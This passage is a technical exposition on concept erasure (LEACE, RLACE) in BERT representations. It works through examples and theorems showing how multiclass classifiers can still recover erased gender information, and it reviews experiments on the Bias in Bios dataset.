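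This condition is demanding. At ε = 0 it forces the two groups to have identical distributions, as the Cramér–Wold argument showed, so no classifier can leak anything, however many classes it has. Even a small positive ε rules out many classifiers that a user might want. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, and that 90% of the nurses but only 10% of the surgeons are women. A perfect profession classifier would have a gap of 1.6. If the representation is guarded with ε = 0.02, the rates at which women and men are labelled "nurse" differ by less than 0.04, while the true rates differ by 0.8. The classifier must therefore make mistakes, and it can be right about at most 62% of the people. As Ravfogel and colleagues point out, Proposition 4.4 requires balance only in the data as a whole, not within each profession, but a skewed profession still limits accuracy in this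 way.

### Why the concept has to be balanced

The derivation gave both groups a weight of ½. If a share p of the people are ⊤, with p above ½, the rule "guess ⊤ when the label is 1" is right with probability

$$p\,q_\top + (1-p)(1-q_\bot),$$

and it has to beat a constant guess that is already right with probability p. A label can carry a good deal of information about the concept and still fail to do so.

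Ravfogel and colleagues give a counterexample in the early version. In their synthetic data, 75% of the people have Z = 1. The task label Y is 1 for 60% of this group and 40% of the other. The vectors have two entries, Y and Z, each with a little noise, and the eraser sets the second entry to zero, leaving only Y. About 82% of people with Y = 1 have Z = 1, as do about 67% of those with Y = 0. The best guess is Z = 1 in both cases, so knowing Y does not make predictions of Z more accurate. But a classifier that predicts Y correctly has an independence gap of 0.4, while a bound of 4ε would require the gap to be zero.

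The gap can be much larger than that with the same 75% majority share. Suppose a classifier gives label 1 to two thirds of the majority group and to nobody in the minority, and that h(X) is a single number that determines this label. Everyone with label 1 belongs to the majority. People with label 0 are half majority and half minority, so a reader can guess their group correctly only half the time. The reader's best overall accuracy is therefore 75%, the same as guessing "majority" for everyone. The accuracy gain is zero, but the gap is 1.33 and the label carries 0.31 bits about the concept.

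Theorem 3.2 does not assume balance, but it does not rule out leakage in this example either. It bounds V-information for discretized models, which is only a rescaled accuracy gain and is therefore zero here. The bound holds, but an ordinary logistic model would still extract all 0.31 bits.

A simple remedy is to replace accuracy with balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each group. Each group then has weight ½ whatever the base rate, and the three-line derivation holds unchanged.

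### Equal means do not give the guarantee

Both results assume a representation that is guarded against thresholds. LEACE and similar erasers instead make the group means equal, which guards against affine predictors under convex losses. The following example, which is not from the paper, shows how much this difference matters when the concept is balanced and the classifier has two classes.

Let the representation be a single number X. For people with Z = ⊤, X is +1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1. For people with Z = ⊥ the signs are reversed, so X is −1 with probability 0.9 and +9 with probability 0.1. Both means are zero:

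$$0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 9 = 0, \qquad -0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 9 = 0.$$

Since the means are already equal, the eraser in *LEACE* returns the data unchanged.

The best logistic probe is constant for the same reason, so the linear certificate in log loss is perfect. With a weight w on X and a constant of zero, a probe's average loss in bits is

$$0.9\log_2(1 + e^{-w}) + 0.1\log_2(1 + e^{9w}).$$

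This is 1 bit at w = 0, 1.02 bits at w = 0.1 and 1.71 bits at w = 1.

Now take the two-class classifier that outputs the sign of X. It is an ordinary log-linear model with a weight of 1 and a constant of 0. It labels 90% of the ⊤ group positive and 90% of the ⊥ group negative, so a reader that goes by the label is right 90% of the time. The label carries

$$1 - H(0.9, 0.1) = 1 - 0.469 \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

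of the one bit there is to know. For ordinary log-linear models, the inequality in Theorem 3.2 therefore fails with only two classes: the V-information is 0 for the vector and 0.53 bits for the label.

Proposition 4.4 remains true, but it gives no comfort. No other threshold on X does better than 90%, so the accuracy gain is 0.4, and the proposition allows a gap of up to 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. The sign classifier's gap is

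$$|0.9 - 0.1| + |0.1 - 0.9| = 1.6,$$

so the bound is tight.

Nobody has to design this classifier with gender in mind. If X is positive for every nurse in the data and negative for every surgeon, a logistic regression trained to tell the two professions apart will learn to classify them by the sign of X.

The example relies on skew, and less information leaks without it. If both groups are symmetric around their shared mean, the side of any flat boundary that contains the mean holds at least half of each group. The two groups' rates on that side can then differ by at most ½, so no such boundary can predict the group with more than 75% accuracy on balanced data. If both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix, equal means make their distributions identical, so nothing leaks. Equal means alone give no such limit, so an auditor would also have to check the shape of the data.

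### The certificate in the experiments

Ravfogel and colleagues had not shown that the representations they tested met the condition Theorem 3.2 requires. They used RLACE, which trains a projection to raise a logistic probe's loss on gender while the probe is trained to lower it. The probe outputs ordinary probabilities, and they discretized only afterwards, when they computed V-information. In the early version, they acknowledge that they had no technique for guarding against discretized models and used ordinary logistic ones as an "(empirically good) approximation".

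A direct technique would be hard to build. The log loss of a logistic probe is convex in its weights, so training reliably finds the best probe. The number of errors is not convex, and finding the most accurate linear threshold in high dimensions is NP-hard in general. Checking one finished classifier is easy, because you only have to count how often each group receives each label, but certifying a representation for every two-class classifier that someone might later train on it is hard.

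The approximation was not perfect. In a footnote to the early version, Ravfogel and colleagues report that logistic regressions trained on the vectors after RLACE converged to high-loss solutions, whereas a composition of two logistic functions predicted gender better than chance, even though its boundary is also linear. They left the explanation to later work, but the example with the skewed groups suggests one. The output of the composition can level off at 0.9 and 0.1, so a person far out on the wrong side adds no more to the loss than any other mistake. On the skewed data, the composition can reduce the loss to nearly 0.47 bits, while a single logistic function cannot get below 1 bit.

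## How three or more classes recover the concept

A two-class label shows only which side of one flat boundary a vector lies on. A classifier with more classes divides the space into a cell for each label, and someone who reads the labels can guess "male" for several cells that do not touch. No linear probe can reproduce that pattern with a single threshold. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that for some data this is enough to recover the whole concept, even when the best logistic probe learns nothing about it from the vector.

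### Four corners of a square

The paper's example has four clusters of vectors, one in each quadrant of the plane. Suppose a quarter of the people are at each of the points (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). Let Z be ⊤ where the two coordinates have the same sign and ⊥ where the signs differ. Neither coordinate alone helps predict Z. Half of the people with a positive first coordinate have Z = ⊤, as do half of those with a negative one, and the same is true of the second coordinate.

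The two groups have the same mean vector:

$$\tfrac12(1,1) + \tfrac12(-1,-1) = (0,0), \qquad \tfrac12(-1,1) + \tfrac12(1,-1) = (0,0).$$

The LEACE eraser therefore leaves the data unchanged. The best logistic probe gives everybody a probability of ½, its loss is 1 bit, and the log-linear V-information is zero.

Now take a downstream classifier with one class per quadrant. Its weight vectors are the corners themselves, and its constants are zero:

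$$\theta_1 = (1,1), \quad \theta_2 = (-1,1), \quad \theta_3 = (-1,-1), \quad \theta_4 = (1,-1).$$

For a person at (1, 1), the four logits are 2, 0, −2 and 0, so the label is class 1. At every corner, the class for the person's own quadrant gets a logit of 2, the two neighbouring classes get 0 and the opposite class gets −2, so the label identifies the quadrant.

The reader receives the label as a one-hot code $(y_1, y_2, y_3, y_4)$ and adds the entries for two opposite quadrants. The sum $y_1 + y_3$ is 1 for everyone with Z = ⊤ and 0 for everyone else. A logistic reader with the score

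$$c\,\big(2(y_1 + y_3) - 1\big)$$

is always right, and its average loss is $\log_2(1 + e^{-c})$. That is 0.45 bits at c = 1 and 0.01 bits at c = 5, and it approaches zero as c grows. The label thus has a V-information of 1 bit, the most that a concept with two values can have. The mutual information was 1 bit all along, and the classifier has only turned it into a form that a log-linear reader can use.

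A two-class classifier does much worse on the same data. A straight line can cut one corner off from the other three, as the rule "⊤ if $x_1 + x_2 > 1$, otherwise ⊥" does. The rule is right about three corners and wrong about (−1, −1), so its accuracy is 75%. A quarter of the people get the first label, and all of them have Z = ⊤. The other three quarters get the second label, and a third of them have Z = ⊤. The label therefore carries

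$$1 - \tfrac34\, H\big(\tfrac13, \tfrac23\big) \approx 1 - 0.75 \times 0.918 \approx 0.31 \text{ bits}.$$

No other line does better. A line with two corners on each side always groups neighbouring corners together, so half the people on each side have Z = ⊤.

An auditor who scored linear probes by AUROC would miss even the 75% rule. Both groups are symmetric around the origin, so every linear score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* warns that an overall AUROC of 0.5 can hide discrimination within subgroups, and the square is an extreme case. Among people with a positive second coordinate, the first coordinate ranks everyone with Z = ⊤ above everyone with Z = ⊥, so the AUROC is 1. Among the rest, the order is reversed and the AUROC is 0. The four-class label reveals both signs, so anyone who sees it can use one rule in the upper half and the opposite rule in the lower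 half. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* includes a test that could catch this by fitting a separate linear probe for the concept within each task class. The test would recover Z completely here if the task separated the upper half from the lower half, but would find much less if the task divided people in an unrelated way.

### Three points on a line

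The effect can also occur with one coordinate and three classes. Let the representation be a single number X, equal to −1, 0 or +1 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. Let Z be ⊤ when X is −1 or +1, and ⊥ when X is 0. The concept is balanced and X has mean 0 for both values of Z, so a logistic probe again learns nothing about Z. The best threshold separates −1 or +1 from the other two values, which gives the same 75% accuracy and 0.31 bits of information about Z as before.

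A classifier with three classes and the scores

$$s_1 = -x - \tfrac12, \qquad s_2 = 0, \qquad s_3 = x - \tfrac12$$

recovers Z exactly:

| X | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | Label | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | ½ | 0 | −1½ | 1 | ⊤ |
| 0 | −½ | 0 | −½ | 2 | ⊥ |
| +1 | −1½ | 0 | ½ | 3 | ⊤ |

The first score is highest below −½, the third is highest above ½, and the constant score is highest in between. The reader guesses ⊤ for labels 1 and 3. Each label's cell, the region where its score is highest, is an interval, as it must be for a log-linear classifier on a line, but the reader's ⊤ region is two intervals with a gap between them. In higher dimensions, each cell is an intersection of half-spaces and is therefore convex. All of the reader's extra power comes from being able to join these convex cells into a region that is not convex.

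### Theorem 3.4

Data on which this works need a certain structure. Ravfogel and colleagues call a distribution K-Voronoi if K flat boundaries can cut the space into regions that each contain only one value of the concept. On the square, the boundaries are the two axes. On the line, they are the points −½ and ½. Theorem 3.4 states that for such data, and for any η > 0, one can construct a multiclass log-linear classifier on h(X) whose label satisfies

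$$I_{\mathcal V}(\hat Y \to Z) > 1 - \eta.$$

The proof builds the classifier from the boundaries. Write boundary k as $\theta_k^\top x + \phi_k = 0$, with $\theta_k$ scaled to length 1, so that $|\theta_k^\top x + \phi_k|$ is the distance from x to the boundary. Each region $R_j$ then has a sign pattern: $\iota_j(k)$ is +1 if the region lies on the positive side of boundary k and −1 if it lies on the negative side. Give each region its own class, with the score

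$$s_j(x) = \alpha \sum_{k} \iota_j(k)\,\big(\theta_k^\top x + \phi_k\big), \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

This is a sum of affine functions and therefore affine, so the classifier is an ordinary log-linear model.

Suppose that x lies in $R_j$. Every term in the score of its own class is then positive and equal to a distance. The score of another class m contains the same terms, but with the opposite sign wherever the two sign patterns disagree. Subtracting one from the other leaves only those terms:

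$$s_j(x) - s_m(x) = 2\alpha \sum_{k:\ \iota_j(k) \neq \iota_m(k)} \big|\theta_k^\top x + \phi_k\big|.$$

The correct class's score therefore exceeds any other class's by 2α times the sum of x's distances to the boundaries that separate their regions. Any two regions lie on opposite sides of at least one boundary, so this difference is positive unless x lies exactly on a boundary. The label therefore identifies the region. The reader gives a score of c to every label whose region contains people with Z = ⊤ and −c to every other label, and its loss approaches zero as c grows.

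Ravfogel and colleagues write the proof for boundaries through the origin, where every $\phi_k$ is zero, but constants do not affect the argument. On the square, the axes have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their four sign patterns produce the four weight vectors given earlier. A person at (1, 1) is at a distance of 1 from each axis. One axis separates the person from each neighbouring quadrant, which gives a lead of 2, and both axes separate the person from the opposite quadrant, which gives a lead of 4. On the line, the construction gives the scores −2x, 1 and 2x. These are the table's scores doubled, plus 1, so they produce the same labels.

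The proof does not use guardedness. The classifier works because the concept still has a simple arrangement in the space, and an eraser that only makes the group means equal can leave that arrangement intact.

### Loose ends

The K in the theorem is the number of boundaries, but the construction needs a class for every region, and there can be far more regions than boundaries. Ten boundaries can cut a space with ten or more dimensions into 1,024 regions, and BERT representations have several hundred dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that a guarded representation may still have "a set of k>2 linear separators that separate Z", although both examples above have only two separators. Going beyond a single threshold requires at least three classes but only two boundaries.

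One class per region is enough, but fewer often suffice. Suppose that everyone inside a triangle has Z = ⊤ and everyone outside has Z = ⊥. The lines along the triangle's three sides divide the plane into seven regions, so the construction uses seven classes, but four are enough. One class has a constant score of 0. Each of the other three corresponds to a side, and its score is zero on that side's line, positive beyond it and negative on the inner side. The constant score is therefore the highest only inside the triangle. The example of three points on a line works the same way, with an interval in place of the triangle.

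A slip in the printed proof concerns what happens as α grows. The paper takes the ratio of the correct class's probability to another class's probability and gives its limit as 1. By the formula above, the ratio is

$$\frac{p_j}{p_m} = e^{\,s_j(x) - s_m(x)},$$

which tends to infinity. It is the correct class's own probability that tends to 1. The conclusion survives, and for an argmax label no limit is needed at all, because any positive α puts the correct class first. The size of α would matter if the classifier drew its label at random from the softmax probabilities. On the square, a label drawn in this way with α = 1 falls in the right pair of quadrants 79% of the time and carries only 0.26 bits about Z. With α = 2, it carries about 0.78 bits.

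The figure of 1 bit also depends on the balance of the concept. If 10% of the people have Z = ⊤, the entropy of Z is only about 0.47 bits, so a V-information above 1 − η is impossible for any small η. The general form of the result is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(\hat Y \to Z) > H(Z) - \eta,$$

and the same proof establishes it.

### How much the condition asks of the data

On a finite dataset, the K-Voronoi condition asks very little if K can be as large as one likes. Choose some points $c_1, c_2, \dots$ as centres, and give class k the score

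$$s_k(x) = c_k^\top x - \tfrac12 \lVert c_k \rVert^2 .$$

This equals $-\tfrac12 \lVert x - c_k \rVert^2$ plus a term that is the same for every class, so the classifier assigns each vector to its nearest centre. The classifiers for the square and the line are both of this type, with the data points as centres. If every vector in the dataset is a centre, every vector gets its own label, and anyone who knows which gender each label goes with can recover gender without error. The only requirement is that no vector occurs with both genders.

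Such a classifier only stores the dataset. Given a new person, it returns the label of the most similar person it has seen, so the accuracy of the reader's guess depends on how similar the two people are. The theorem is more relevant to real systems when a few regions separate the concept, because the same boundaries may then work on new people.

Real groups also overlap, and the theorem as stated does not cover regions that contain a few exceptions. The construction still works, but it leaks less. If 5% of the people in each quadrant had the other value of Z, a reader could use the same four-class label to guess Z correctly 95% of the time, and the label would carry 0.71 bits of information about Z.

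### Whether a stronger certificate would prevent it

The square alone does not show that the extra classes cause the leakage. Theorem 3.2's guarantee for two classes assumes guardedness against hard decisions, which the data on the square lack because a threshold on them is right 75% of the time. Even a two-class label leaks 0.31 bits there. A fair comparison needs data on which every threshold does little better than chance.

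The example with three points on a line extends to such a case. Suppose there are 51 points on a line, at 0, 1, 2, ..., 50, with 1% of the people at each end and 2% at every other point. Z is ⊤ at the even numbers and ⊥ at the odd ones, so each group contains half of the people and has a mean of 25. As a threshold moves along the line, its accuracy alternately rises and falls, and the best linear rule is right 51% of the time, only 1 percentage point better than chance. By Proposition 4.4, any two-class classifier has an independence gap of at most 0.04, and its label gives at most 0.02 bits of information about Z.

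Now give each point a class of its own, with the score

$$s_k(x) = kx - \tfrac12 k^2, \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, 50.$$

At each point, the class with the same number scores highest, so the predicted label carries the full bit of information about the concept, and anyone who guesses ⊤ for even labels and ⊥ for odd ones is always right.

So the two-class result does not hold for every number of classes, even under the stronger, accuracy-based form of guardedness. On this line, it takes 51 classes for the result to fail, compared with three when a single threshold can already reach 75% accuracy.

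### Logits, probabilities and labels

Only one kind of step between the vector and the reader's guess is not affine, and the square shows where that step lets the concept leak. Suppose the reader could see the classifier's logits, its softmax probabilities or its label. By the equal-means theorem, applied to the output instead of the vector, a log-linear reader learns nothing about the concept if and only if the output has the same mean in both groups. For the four-class classifier with the weights given above, the means are as follows.

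| Output | Value at (1, 1) | Mean for Z = ⊤ | Mean for Z = ⊥ | V-information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | (2, 0, −2, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 bits |
| Probabilities | (0.776, 0.105, 0.014, 0.105) | (0.395, 0.105, 0.395, 0.105) | (0.105, 0.395, 0.105, 0.395) | 1 bit |
| One-hot label | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (½, 0, ½, 0) | (0, ½, 0, ½) | 1 bit |

The reader's method of adding the entries for opposite quadrants always gives zero on logits, because $\theta_1 + \theta_3 = 0$. For example, a person at (1, 1) gets 2 − 2, and a person at (−1, 1) gets 0 + 0. Other affine scores on the logits do no better in log loss, because they are also affine scores on h(X). However, a hard threshold on the first logit picks out the corner (1, 1) and reaches 75% accuracy, just as the same threshold on h(X) would.

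Softmax first exponentiates the logits, and exponentials of opposite numbers do not cancel. At (1, 1), the exponentials for the two matching quadrants add up to $e^2 + e^{-2} \approx 7.52$, while those for the other two add up to 2. After division by the total, the two pairs have probabilities of 0.79 and 0.21. At a corner with Z = ⊥, the figures are the other way round. For a vector anywhere in the plane, the sum for classes 1 and 3 is

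$$p_1 + p_3 = \frac{\cosh(x_1 + x_2)}{\cosh(x_1 + x_2) + \cosh(x_1 - x_2)},$$

where $\cosh(t) = (e^t + e^{-t})/2$. This exceeds ½ exactly when $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign. A threshold of ½ on the sum therefore separates the quadrants correctly everywhere off the axes, not only at the four corners.

Smaller weights weaken this signal, although a reader with exact probabilities can compensate by using larger weights. Multiplying all four weight vectors by 0.1 gives probabilities at (1, 1) of about 0.302, 0.247, 0.203 and 0.247, and the two pairs add up to 0.505 and 0.495. Rounded to two decimal places, the probabilities are 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.25. Both pairs now add up to 0.50, the group means of the rounded probabilities are equal, and a log-linear reader learns nothing from them. The argmax label still carries the full bit, because it depends only on which score is highest. In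 this case, a company that replaced precise probabilities with labels to reveal less would reveal more to a log-linear reader than if it had rounded the probabilities.

The classifier and reader together can also be seen as a small neural network, with the four classes as hidden units, softmax or argmax as the nonlinearity, and the reader as the output layer. This network can tell whether two signs agree, which a log-linear model alone cannot do. *LEACE* says in its introduction that if no predictor in a family can use the concept, then a model cannot use it either, "at least if" the family is expressive enough relative to the model. Log-linear probes do not meet this condition when the model is a pipeline that takes an argmax and then applies another log-linear model.

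### How the reader encodes the label

Without the one-hot code, the reader could not add the entries for opposite quadrants. If it received a single number from 1 to 4 instead, its success would depend on the order in which somebody had happened to number the quadrants:

| Numbers for the quadrants with Z = ⊤ | Numbers for the quadrants with Z = ⊥ | V-information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 1 bit |
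| 1 and 3 | 2 and 4 | about 0.15 bits |
| 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 0 bits |

In the first row, one threshold between 2 and 3 separates the groups. In the last row, both groups have a mean of 2.5, so the equal-means theorem rules out any gain. The middle row numbers the quadrants in order around the square. In all three cases the label identifies the quadrant and has a mutual information of 1 bit with Z.

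An awkward numbering of the classes does not protect the concept, because anyone who has the labels can one-hot encode them with one line of code. But an audit that used the raw numbers could report zero leakage even when the labels reveal the concept completely.

### Existence and training

Theorem 3.4 proves that a suitable classifier exists, but not that training for an ordinary task finds it. Ravfogel and colleagues claim only that such a model "can be constructed" and that it recovers the concept "in some cases". Their proof starts from boundaries that separate the values of the concept Z, whereas someone training a profession classifier provides only profession labels.

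The square can be extended so that training does not lead to the constructed classifier. Each vector gets a third and a fourth coordinate, also equal to +1 or −1 and independent of the first two, and the four professions correspond to the four quadrants of these new coordinates. The first two coordinates don't help predict profession, so putting weight on them cannot lower the training loss. A classifier that ignores them can predict every profession correctly, and its label is independent of Z. A four-class classifier that reveals Z still exists on the same vectors, but training on this task does not favor it.

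Training does find such a classifier if the professions occupy the corners of the original square. Suppose nurses are at (1, 1), dietitians at (−1, −1), surgeons at (−1, 1) and pastors at (1, −1), in equal numbers. Suppose also that 90% of the nurses and dietitians are women, and 90% of the surgeons and pastors are men. Both genders have a mean vector of zero, so the linear certificate in log loss is perfect. A classifier trained on these professions learns the quadrants and always predicts the profession correctly. Its label lets a reader guess gender correctly 90% of the time and carries 0.53 bits of information about gender, and the certificate does not limit this leakage. The true profession carries exactly as much information, so the classifier reveals nothing about gender that a correct list of professions would not.

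Someone who wants a classifier that reveals more than the task requires has to search for one, using examples with known genders. The obvious method is to train the classifier and the reader together to predict gender. Training either one alone as an ordinary logistic regression is a convex problem, but training them together is not, so the search can stop at a poor solution even where Theorem 3.4 guarantees that a nearly perfect one exists.

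## The experiment on biographies

Theorem 3.4 shows that a multiclass classifier can reveal an erased concept if the data have a suitable arrangement, but not whether real representations have one. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on BERT's vectors for short biographies. After erasing gender, they trained classifiers with four or eight classes to reveal it, and these could usually recover almost all of it. Two-class classifiers trained only to predict professions leaked little information about gender.

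### Biographies as vectors

The biographies come from Bias in Bios, a dataset that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected from the web and released in 2019. Each biography has a profession label and a binary gender label. Ravfogel and colleagues reused the split from *Null It Out*, with 255,710 biographies for training, 39,369 for development and 98,344 for testing.

BERT puts a marker at the start of every text, and researchers often use BERT's final vector for that marker as a summary of the text. Ravfogel and colleagues did the same, then reduced each vector to 256 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most.

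### An eraser trained as a game

Their eraser was RLACE, short for relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure, which Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, had introduced earlier that year. It is a game between a projection P and a log-linear predictor θ. The predictor tries to lower its loss on gender, and the projection tries to raise that loss by deleting k directions from the vectors:

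$$\max_{P}\ \min_{\theta}\ \sum_n \ell\big(z_n,\ \theta^\top P x_n\big), \qquad P = I - W^\top W.$$

The rows of W are the k deleted directions, at right angles to each other and of length 1, and ℓ is the log loss. The RLACE paper prints the game with the minimum on the outside, but the projection P has to be chosen first and work against every predictor chosen afterwards. If P were chosen after a fixed predictor, it would only need to delete the one direction that predictor used.

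Projections of this kind do not form a convex set, because the average of two of them is usually not a projection. RLACE therefore searches a larger set that contains all such averages, and converts the result to a projection at the end. Ravfogel and colleagues claim in the RLACE paper that this makes the game convex–concave, a type of game with well-understood solutions, but the claim is wrong for log loss. The projection that hides gender deletes a single direction, and averaging it with a projection that deletes a different single direction gives an invertible matrix. A predictor can undo this matrix by adjusting its weights, so the average hides nothing. If the problem were concave, the average would hide gender at least as well as the two projections do on average.

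In practice, RLACE alternates between gradient steps on the predictor and on the projection. The RLACE paper acknowledges that the objective did not converge smoothly, so it regularly froze the projection, trained a new classifier against it until that classifier stopped improving, and kept the projection that led to the highest loss. The biography experiment selected its projections by the same criterion.

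For a concept with two values, the equal-means theorem determines which single direction to delete, because a projection that deletes one direction makes the group means equal only if that direction runs along the line between them. The RLACE paper derives the corresponding result for squared error, where the best direction to delete is the covariance between the vectors and the concept. Iterative nullspace projection usually deletes a different direction, which leaves part of the difference between the means.

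The RLACE paper's own results on the biographies show how much the choice of direction matters. It used the same split, but kept 300 dimensions:

| Eraser | Directions deleted | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.32% | 79.14% |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 1 | 98.98% | 79.09% |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 100 | 53.21% | 71.94% |
| RLACE | 1 | 52.48% | 78.86% |

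Always guessing the more common gender is right 53.52% of the time, so deleting one direction out of 300 was enough to stop a linear probe from predicting gender. Other kinds of model could still use the remaining 299 directions. On a different set of vectors, which represented single words, the RLACE paper found that nonlinear classifiers still predicted gender with over 90% accuracy after the erasure. It therefore advised users to pass the erased vectors only to linear classifiers, "such as the last layer of a neural network". A softmax classifier is a typical last layer, so the biography experiment tested whether this advice was safe.

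### What Ravfogel and colleagues measured

For the two-class part of the experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues sampled 15 pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse, or professor and attorney. They trained a separate RLACE projection for each pair, using the biographies of those two professions. The early version of the paper lists all 15 pairs, but the appendix of the published version omits professor and teacher. The pairs include only ten of the dataset's 28 professions. Fifteen random pairs from the full list would include about 19 on average, so the sample almost certainly came from a shorter list.

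They checked each projection by training new logistic regressions to predict gender from the erased vectors, and none did more than 2% better than always guessing the majority gender. If no linear threshold could gain more than 2 percentage points on balanced data, Proposition 4.4 would limit the independence gap of any two-class classifier to 0.08, and the classifier's predicted label could carry at most 0.04 bits about gender. But the check covers only the thresholds that logistic regression found, and a better one may exist.

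They then compared three quantities for each pair:

- the information about gender that a logistic regression can extract from the original vectors, before any erasure;
- the leakage through a task classifier, a logistic regression trained to tell the two professions apart from the erased vectors;
- the leakage through a constructed classifier, trained on the erased vectors together with its reader to reveal gender.

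To build the constructed classifier, they trained the composition of two logistic functions,

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,\sigma(\alpha^\top h(x)) + \gamma\big),$$

to predict gender. The inner function plays the part of the downstream classifier and the outer one the part of the reader. During training, the outer function sees the inner one's exact probability. According to the early version, they afterwards replaced this probability with a hard label and trained a new reader on the labels alone, so the final measurement does not depend on information that a label would lose.

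The early version reports all three quantities for a range of values of δ, the fixed probability that a discretized reader gives to its guess. This makes the scores harder to interpret. For a balanced concept, a reader's score is 1 bit minus its discretized log loss. The score is highest when δ equals the reader's accuracy, so the same reader can look good or bad depending on δ:

| Reader's accuracy | δ = 0.75 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
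|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.06 | −0.67 | −1.49 |
| 99% | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 99.9% | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

A score can be negative because a reader forced to answer with 99.9% confidence loses almost 10 bits for each mistake. Small values of δ, however, give an almost perfect reader a mediocre score.

### Two classes leak a little

The original vectors scored high at some values of δ, as expected, since a linear probe can predict gender from them with 99% accuracy. The constructed two-class classifiers scored much lower, but above zero, and the task classifiers scored lower still. Ravfogel and colleagues describe this ranking rather than exact values.

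The order fits the two-class theory, since RLACE does not provide the guardedness that Theorem 3.2 assumes. Ravfogel and colleagues interpret the leakage through the constructed classifiers as a sign that RLACE does not protect against every linear adversary.

The constructed classifiers also give only a lower bound on what a two-class label can reveal, because joint training can miss the best classifier. Converting the inner probability into a label can also make the gender prediction less accurate. The trained composition may switch its gender prediction where the inner probability is, say, 0.8, whereas the label changes at 0.5. The two boundaries are parallel but may be in different places, and the label's boundary may separate the genders less well.

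The low scores of the task classifiers are weaker evidence for RLACE than they seem. In the early version, Ravfogel and colleagues conclude from them that RLACE provides decent protection in practice. But they compare the scores with what a probe can extract from the original vectors, not with the leakage through a profession classifier trained on those vectors. For many pairs of professions, that leakage would have been small anyway. If 45% of professors and 40% of attorneys were women, and the data contained equally many professors and attorneys, a classifier that always named the right profession would reveal about 0.002 bits about gender, with or without an eraser. One would have to measure the same classifiers before and after the erasure to credit RLACE with the low scores.

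### Four to eight classes recover gender

In the multiclass part, Ravfogel and colleagues replaced the inner logistic function with a softmax layer of K units, where K was 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. They again trained the whole network to predict gender, for 25,000 batches of 2,048 examples, or about 200 passes through the full training set. The early version then describes the same conversion as before, in which each vector gets the label of the unit with the highest probability and a new logistic reader predicts gender from the one-hot code of that label. Ravfogel and colleagues call these labels, which have no meaning of their own, pseudo-labels.

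They found a classifier whose labels were highly predictive of gender "for all professions", apparently meaning each profession pair. In most cases, four or eight classes were enough to recover almost all the gender information. The early version gives a V-information of about 1 bit at δ = 0.999. By the table above, a reader that gets 1% of people wrong scores only 0.90 bits at that setting, so a score close to 1 means the reader was almost never wrong. So the labels revealed gender about as accurately as a linear probe could predict it from unedited vectors in the RLACE paper.

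The small number of classes is the most informative part of this result, because it means the classifier cannot have succeeded by giving every vector its own label. A four-class classifier on 256-dimensional vectors has 1,028 weights and constants, and it assigns each vector to one of four convex cells. If those cells match gender almost perfectly across thousands of biographies, gender must still have a simple arrangement in the erased space. Ravfogel and colleagues similarly attribute the leakage to a mismatch between the linear eraser and the region of space that encodes gender, which is not purely linear.

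### A neural probe with a narrow middle

The classifier and its reader together form a small neural network, so one could object that the experiment only repeats on biographies what *Null It Out* and the RLACE paper had already reported for word vectors. If a network can decode gender from the vectors, it is unsurprising that a network trained to do so succeeds.

The objection is partly right, because the experiment does measure how well a nonlinear model can decode gender. But this model is more restricted than an ordinary neural probe. An ordinary probe's hidden layer can pass on many exact numbers, whereas here gender must be predicted from the argmax alone, which is one of K labels and carries at most 2 bits when K = 4. Nearly perfect recovery under this restriction is stronger evidence than an accurate neural probe would be, since it shows that the output of an ordinary softmax classifier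 contains enough information to predict gender.

The labels revealed little with two classes and almost everything with four or eight, even though the two-class and multiclass experiments used the same kind of vectors, the same eraser and nearly the same training procedure. The theory predicts such a jump.

The evidence is also limited to one dataset, one language model, one eraser and one concept with two values. RLACE leaves small differences between the group means, unlike LEACE, which removes them exactly on the data used to fit it. Those differences alone are unlikely to explain the result, since probes for them gained less than 2%, and the example of the square shows that a multiclass label can fully reveal the concept even when the means are exactly equal. Still, the experiment did not test an exact eraser. The published paper and the RLACE paper both link to code on GitHub, which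 other researchers could build on to test different erasers and models.

The largest gap in the experiment is that Ravfogel and colleagues measured both task classifiers and constructed ones in the two-class part, but report only constructed ones in the multiclass part. The natural test would be a classifier trained to choose among all 28 professions, as a recruitment site might use. It would have far more classes than the four or eight that were enough to reveal gender, but its training would not reward arranging them to reveal it.

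## What classifiers trained for ordinary tasks reveal

Belrose and colleagues tested an ordinary classifier for all 28 professions on BERT's vectors for the biographies, before and after LEACE erased gender. For each profession, they compared how often the classifier recognised the women and the men who worked in it. They did not train a reader on the predicted professions.

### The gap in true positive rates

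The true positive rate for nurses is the share of actual nurses whom the classifier labels as nurses. The gap is the difference between this rate for women and for men. With Y for a person's true profession and Ŷ for the predicted one,

$$\mathrm{GAP}_y = P(\hat Y = y \mid Y = y, \text{woman}) - P(\hat Y = y \mid Y = y, \text{man}).$$

Belrose and colleagues combined the gaps for all the professions into a root mean square, so that positive and negative gaps could not cancel out:

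| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

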